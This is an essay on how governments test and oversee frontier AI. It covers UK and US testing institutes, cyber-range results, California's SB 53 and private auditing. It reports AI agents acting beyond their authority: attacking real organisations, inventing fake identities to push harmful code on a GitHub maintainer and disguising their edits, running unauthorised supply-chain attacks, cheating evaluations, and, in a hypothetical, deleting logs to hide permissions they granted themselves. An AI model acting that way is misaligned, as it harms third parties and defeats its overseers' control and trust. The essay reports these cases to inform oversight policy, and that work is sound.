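Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, while the European AI Office's safety unit has a total staff of just over 40. AISI has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, often before release, but it needs their consent and cannot stop a release. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has no more power than AISI and about an eighth of its funding.

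### How Britain found its testers

AISI hired quickly from the start. According to the list of posts on its website, it hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and began testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near several of the companies whose models it tests.

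A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. Its technical staff came from universities, AI safety organisations and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut. AISI can offer them work that is hard to find elsewhere, because its researchers often get models before the public does and with some safeguards off. Academics usually get a model when it is released to the public, with its safeguards on.

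Developers get free expert testing in return, and they would presumably rather learn about weaknesses from AISI than from criminals. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By July, another of its teams was attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

The arrangement has drawbacks for the public. AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders learn only what the institute publishes. Staff who hope to return to OpenAI or Anthropic might also be tempted to judge those companies' models leniently, although AISI published unflattering findings on both companies in 2026.

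### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

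An attacker taking over a company's network has to chain dozens of such steps together, and getting stuck on one can end the attack. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step route from first scouting to full control. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

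Ten attempts is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker who can try ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is 30 percent, and about a 50 percent chance even if it is 7 percent.

This calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. That was true in the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so it might do better with a higher limit.

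AISI's tests now become too easy within months. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but a newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

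| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy had no planted route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The network's computers had automated protection, but no staff responded to alarms, and AISI had to switch off one Windows security feature for technical reasons.

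GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. The simulated network took five months to build, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Skilled labor is the main expense in tests like this. A legislature that used one of these simulations to define a dangerous model could expect to replace the simulation within a year.

AISI's results can still be useful to a government that can't block a release. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre advised British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It thought the newest models might be able to break into some British company networks on their own, but cautioned that the test did not show they could reliably break into a well-defended one.

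### When the testers lost control of a test

Zero Energy also had a router error that let the models reach internal systems AISI had meant to keep closed at the start, so they began closer to their goal than intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that all the runs took place with the internet off, which AISI had good reason to insist on after what had happened in July.

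AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs.

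The worst case took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One of the agents tried to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project there. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left accounts and instructions for other agents, which later agents found and used. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that GitHub confirmed a violation of its terms of service.

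The agents' actions began on 25 July, but nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

AISI also found faults in its instructions. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks that agents could attack but did not explain what use of the internet was allowed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without network sandboxing, and found their attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI says that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had considered open access an acceptable risk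 with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

AISI had more reason than most organisations to expect trouble. It had already built a test of whether agents can break out of sandboxes. On 21 July, four days before the first action, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and AISI published a study that found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI's staff had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it to this test in time.

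A government that sets up its own testing body therefore needs security engineers as well as people who understand models, because somebody has to check that each task is solvable, control the network traffic and watch the agents while they run. A weaker institute could easily have had the same incident without noticing it. AISI has since said it will require a specific reason for internet access, add real-time monitoring and check that tasks are solvable as intended. It also planned an outside review by METR, which had just examined the Hugging Face breach. The choice of the same organisation suggests that there are few qualified reviewers.

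### GPT-6 Astra before its release

AISI applied lessons from earlier incidents when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release. Gooding explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that researchers gave Astra difficult hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made it appear that internet access happened to be available. Other AI models simulated the response to everything Astra did, so Astra could not reach a real network or person.

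The testers were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed one outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

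OpenAI had presented Astra as the better-behaved model. Gooding quotes OpenAI's announcement that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be correct, since AISI chose conditions likely to lead a model to break the rules. But anyone who had read only the announcement would have expected Astra to follow the rules better than Sol, whereas AISI found it worse in this respect. This alone makes an official tester worth having, even if it can't stop a release.

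Gooding also reports figures from OpenAI's system card, which probably come from a different set of AISI's runs. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attempted attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When the instructions forbade it, Astra attempted them in 2 of 500, or 0.4 percent. Forbidding internet access in the July prompt might have prevented much of the trouble, although Mythos 5 could respond differently from Astra. It would not be enough by itself, because if the lower rate held in practice, about 40 of 10,000 agents working on similarly hard tasks would still attempt attacks.

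The simulation protected the public but made the results harder to interpret, because Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. It may have attacked only because it thought nobody was real, in which case the test overstates the danger. It may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. AISI thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and notes that other models have mistaken real environments for simulated ones before taking unauthorised actions.

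OpenAI had at least some of these findings when it began to release Astra on 3 September, because it published them in the system card. Its standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the release may well have been reasonable. But AISI had no say in the release, and the public did not see the 29.2 percent figure until 28 September.

### When a developer declines

Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. According to a law firm's note published on Mondaq in September 2026, this was the first time a major model had not been submitted. AISI had particular reason to want to test it, because the previous version had taken 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in July.

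If developers can choose which models AISI tests, its results on those models also become less informative. Suppose developers release ten models in a year and withhold from AISI the two that worry them most. AISI could honestly report good results for all eight it tested, and readers would think the ten were safer than they are. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for its decision, such as a tight schedule, but AISI can't require it to explain.

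Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to put AISI on a statutory footing and create a new independent body to oversee AI. A law that guaranteed only AISI's existence and budget would protect it from an unsympathetic minister, but would not have given it access to Mythos 5.1. To get that access, AISI would need a legal right to examine models before release, and a developer that refused would have to face a fine or a delay.

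The case for keeping AISI voluntary is that developers may be franker with a tester that can't punish them. If AISI could block releases, companies might send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. The committee's proposal could avoid some of this by having AISI do the testing and the separate body make the decisions. However, the voluntary arrangement didn't produce any frankness about Mythos 5.1, because AISI never got to test it before release.

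Some in the industry support a larger role for AISI. OpenAI has suggested that it should be central to any new British regime, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Bloomberg columnist that it would be a good candidate for evaluating models. However, British law would probably mainly affect models offered in Britain, and a developer could respond by releasing a model elsewhere first. The government had not published a consultation on an AI bill by mid-September.

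### CAISI's money, directors and silence

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It tests unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. In late 2024, it worked with AISI to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The two institutes also published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

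*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that November, gave a bleak account of CAISI's condition. The administration had by then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI receives $10 million a year. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that pays for about 33 people and leaves nothing for computing power.

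The administration hired a CAISI director in April and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason for his departure and made Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, acting director. Raman was already running the office that oversees CAISI. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

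Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The article contrasts CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results.

Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. The administration relies on what President Trump calls "self-policing" by AI companies, so a report that one of their models was dangerous would be awkward for the White House. A director without a permanent appointment is also less able to resist pressure.

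Others argue that closeness to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both. When the Commerce Department acted against Claude Fable 5 in June, the head of its export control bureau could not say clearly whether CAISI had tested the jailbreak. If White House officials were used to asking CAISI for evidence, they might order a test before making such a decision. They could also support a larger budget for CAISI in Congress.

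These benefits depend on what officials do with results they dislike, and outsiders can't judge that unless CAISI publishes its results. AISI is also part of a government, but its published reports have embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. That is fairly good evidence that nobody is suppressing all the bad news. CAISI apparently stopped publishing before the new reporting arrangement began, so the White House may not be the cause. If CAISI resumed publishing in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, the reporting arrangement would be much less worrying.

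The administration has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate its AI policy, but the force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that the force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance. CAISI could not check very many claims with its funding of $10 million a year.

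### Thirty days of voluntary access

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework for early government access to covered frontier models. As MeriTalk explains, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order says the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore offer less time, or none, without breaking any rule, though the action against Fable 5 ten days after the order gave companies a reason to cooperate.

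Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days, and a tester with enough machines could do all 12 runs at once. Staff would have the rest of the month to read the records and follow up anything strange. They could not build another test like Zero Energy in that time, so the government would need a permanent team to prepare tests for future models.

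Testers given much less time can end up with little to report. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had three days with Astra. Gooding reports that the model expressed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but said that under these conditions its results were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

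### What Congress could change

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has a bill to write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of AISI's budget, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

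Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish but would not make developers submit their models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, access to covered models before first release and again after substantial changes. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

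The NSA would have 30 days to review a version, with a possible extension of another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but if the agency is short of staff, developers could release versions without the mandatory review once the deadline passes. If developers release 40 covered versions a year and each review takes the full 60 days, the NSA would need six or seven teams working at any time. With three teams, it could finish about 18 reviews a year, and the other 22 versions could go on sale without one.

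Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has many people with clearances and some of the government's best hackers. But it would probably classify much of what it found, so customers and other developers would learn little from its reviews. It would presumably also need help from other agencies to judge a model's knowledge of biology.

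Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, and to deal with competition and data protection in the technology industry. They reject the idea that the industry could do most of this itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, whereas AI has no such laws or agency.

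A new agency with its own statute could combine AISI's skills with the power to stop a release. But it would recruit from the same small group of specialists as AISI, the European AI Office and the companies. If it were also responsible for competition and data protection, model testing could get too little attention. Expanding CAISI would be quicker, since it already has agreements with the main developers.

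All of these proposals now depend on a new Congress. The American AI Security Act was with two House committees in November. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a broader AI bill and might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to work on AI safety bills.

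Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a mandatory review would need Republican support even to reach the president, who has opposed broader AI regulation. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. More money for CAISI is probably easier to get, since the House committee backed the bill unanimously and the main complaint was that $20 million was too little.

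## California's duty on developers to disclose

Congress is still debating what to require of frontier developers, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, and the state can seek fines if they don't follow what they publish. A state with few AI specialists can administer the law because no official has to test a model or approve a release.

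### Trust but verify

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify".

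The developers have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, as in other management-based regulation. But it requires them to publish the design so that other people can check it. The disclosures are also supposed to help legislators write better laws later, which is one answer to the evidence dilemma.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended independent verification of companies' claims as well as publication, drawing on the history of consumer products and energy. They wanted protection for whistleblowers, reports of harm after release, and evaluations by outsiders, with legal safe harbours for the evaluators.

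SB 53 includes the first two. On outside evaluation, it only requires a large developer to disclose how it uses evaluators and how far they were involved with each model, so a developer can comply by writing that nobody outside the company was involved. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch". SB 1047 originally required third-party audits, and Wiener has predicted that such provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

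### Who has to disclose, and what

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

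In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed the compute threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's models fell below it, although CAISI had found them far easier to jailbreak than comparable American models. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold.

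The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A developer can discount information that is also publicly available, unless the only other source is another AI model. Anthropic's main defence of Claude Fable 5, that weaker models could do the same, would carry less weight under this definition.

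Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. A developer could therefore apparently change a rule, release a model under the new one, and tell the public afterwards.

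The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. The Act doesn't specify which officials may ask to see the full text.

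Some of the information goes only to the state. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California therefore gets information even about models that a company never intends to sell, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Three offices and their staff

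SB 53 divides the work among existing offices and doesn't require any of them to hire technical staff.

| Office | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, reviews the incident reports, publishes yearly totals |
| Attorney General | Receives whistleblowers' reports, sues for penalties |
| Department of Technology | Reviews the definitions each year |

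Cal OES is the state's disaster agency. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, but most of the money is for grants and disaster funding (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). It is hard to tell from these figures how many people there can interpret an AI incident. At least one probably can, because Michael Chen joined the office after helping write the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 study of SB 53 while at Oxford.

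The Attorney General's department asked for $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds for its new duties, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. At $300,000 a person, that would pay for about 14 people, and many of them would need to be lawyers because the department has to bring lawsuits. The department also expected to spend around $250,000 a year on consultants, which might not pay for one full-time specialist in frontier models.

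The Act also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, with expert staff to run it. But that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the first step is for a committee to write a plan.

### What happens to one incident report

Suppose that on 1 March, staff at a large developer discover that a model they use for programming has been deleting entries from its own activity log to hide that it gave itself extra permissions. The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The Act lists four kinds:

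- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

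Only the last could apply here, and the company is the first to judge whether the increase in risk is material. If it decides that a few deleted log entries don't meet that standard, it files nothing, and the state will probably never learn of the deletions unless an employee reports them.

If the company decides to report, it must notify Cal OES by 16 March, 15 days after the discovery. The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The Act doesn't require the company to attach the log or explain how it fixed the problem. If the company learns more on 20 March, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

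Cal OES must review what it receives and can ask the company questions, but the Act gives it no express power to compel answers, inspect the model or halt its use. Its most useful option may be to forward the report to an agency with more expertise, such as the federal government's CAISI, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The Attorney General can sue if the company reported late or made a materially misleading statement, and could then seek the log through the courts, though probably months after it was needed.

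The developer has only 24 hours to report if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must warn whichever authority is appropriate, which could be a local police force with no knowledge of AI.

The list of incidents leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the theft would not be reportable as long as nobody had yet been harmed. The Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody, apparently was not reportable either. The fourth category comes closest to covering it, because some of the agents had falsified parts of their own records, but OpenAI could have argued that these small tests did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. OpenAI did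 disclose the attack to the European AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes.

Even a broader definition would have given California little warning. If the 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the company could have waited until 4 August to report it, after officials had already read about it in the news.

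### Employees who speak up

The state can't look inside a company, so it depends heavily on people who work there. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

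SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The title slightly overstates the problem, because SB 53 preserves an older California law under which other employees can report violations. The gap is in protection for those employees when they report dangers that break no law. For example, an engineer who maintains the servers might notice AI agents using them to pass messages to each other. She might have nothing illegal to report, and SB 53 might not protect her if she told the Attorney General anyway.

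### How good the published frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed grading of safety frameworks. It scores documents from 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

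The paper also reports a "peer ceiling", which combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. For example, one company might score 80 percent for its risk officer and zero for internal audits, while another scores the reverse. With equal weights, each would average 40 percent, but a company that copied both practices would average 80 percent. Across all the criteria, the ceiling was 54 percent.

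| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and other mitigations) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. They could appoint an executive responsible for risk, as banks do, but the median score for this was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. By contrast, the ceiling for analysis is low partly because nobody has worked out some of the methods yet.

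Other weaknesses make the frameworks hard to enforce. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified. Several measured their own risk against their competitors', which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some had also weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

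These scores are based on documents, so a careful company with a badly written framework would do poorly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from what a company writes, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. All six authors did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that had rated developers before, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of them. A different benchmark could easily move the median from 18 to 30 percent, but commitments worded as "may consider" would probably still be unenforceable.

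The study appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has improved the frameworks. Grading the 2026 versions against the same criteria would be a fairly easy way to find out.

### The first year

Much of what happened under SB 53 in 2026 is not public, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first annual summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, and it must be anonymous and aggregated. If Cal OES reviewed only three incidents, it may be able to say little without identifying a company.

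*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, calls the law a critical first step but notes that risks which had been hypothetical became serious and documented within a year of the law's passage. California still has to decide how much detail frameworks should include and how to sort through information about incidents. It also needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

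Some of the contributors have a stake in the approach. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this assessment and the 2025 California report. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the assessment, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the assessment, has joined OpenAI. Companies subject to the law therefore now employ some of the few people who know it best. Both men did their work on the assessment before they moved, and there is no sign that this biased their conclusions.

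AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* had similarly argued that timely disclosures give the state the data to deal with risks as they emerge. The Hugging Face attack complicates that argument because it was such a risk, and the law did not require an incident report.

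OpenAI raised concerns about SB 53 before it passed, but in August the company asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Whether a published promise can be enforced

Wiener has suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop any promise by publishing a new policy. ARI expects that, without outside verification, the state will catch only fairly egregious violations.

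Defenders reply that the law makes a developer's safety promises enforceable. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment, but now it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that regular reports create a continuous feedback loop, and argues that the law creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. The last claim seems too strong, because the operative sections require a developer to follow its own framework and not to mislead anyone about it, but don't specify how rigorous the framework must be.

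How well enforcement works depends on the wording of the promise. Suppose a framework says, "Outside testers will have ten working days with every new frontier model before release", and the company gives them three. The dates alone would prove the violation. If the framework instead promises "adequate time, where appropriate", the Attorney General would need experts to argue that three days was inadequate, and the company would have better-paid experts to argue that it was fine. Because a clear promise makes a company easier to fine, its lawyers have good reason to recommend vaguer wording in the next version.

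The penalty is also small. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The state could seek more if it counted several violations, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. The penalty section names only large developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue could hide an incident without risking this fine. A public finding that a large developer broke a safety promise might hurt it more than the fine, especially if customers or investors noticed.

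New York's legislature tried to set a minimum standard with the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and ARI praised it for requiring reasonable safety protocols. That requirement stops a company from promising nothing, but a judge, who has even less technical help than a regulator, must decide what is reasonable. The governor signed the Act in December 2025, and AEI now groups it with the California and Illinois laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws still differ on details. Illinois, for example, will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

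California could make frameworks more enforceable without judging which safeguards are best. It could require companies to state what will trigger each commitment, what they will do, by when, and who is responsible. It could also ask companies to adopt governance practices that a competitor already follows, such as naming a risk officer, although companies might then hesitate to be the first to promise anything.

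## Private auditors in Illinois and California

California's SB 53 lets each large developer decide whether anyone outside the company checks its safety promises. Illinois will require a yearly check from 2028, by an auditor the developer hires. In September 2026, California passed two laws about who may do this kind of work. Auditors let a state use specialists it would struggle to recruit, but the state then has to judge the auditors, whose income comes from the companies they examine.

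### Private regulators for hire

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed the most ambitious version of this idea. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a model in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses competing private regulators to achieve them. The private regulators work out the detailed requirements and build the technology to check that companies meet them. Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adds that companies building or using AI would have to contract with one of these regulators, and that the government could authorise the regulators to fine their own customers.

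Companies that can choose their regulator would normally pick the most lenient one. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator keep its licence only if it achieves outcomes set by the government, so regulators could compete on price and convenience but not by delivering less safety. This works only if officials can measure the outcomes. They could count how often chatbots give wrong medical advice, but catastrophes are too rare for a count to reliably distinguish careful regulators from careless ones. Suppose a careful regulator and a careless one each have three clients for five years, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent for each of the careful regulator's clients and 2 percent for each of the careless one's. The careful regulator then has a 93 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 74 percent chance. The government would most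 likely see two clean records and renew both licences.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of its largest inspirations. It proposes that private bodies write standards, evaluate models and audit developers, and that they compete to find better methods, partly by using AI agents.

California's SB 813 was similar at first. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private organisations for three years at a time to certify models. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption and the certificates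 before the bill passed.

### Who hires the auditor and who reads the report

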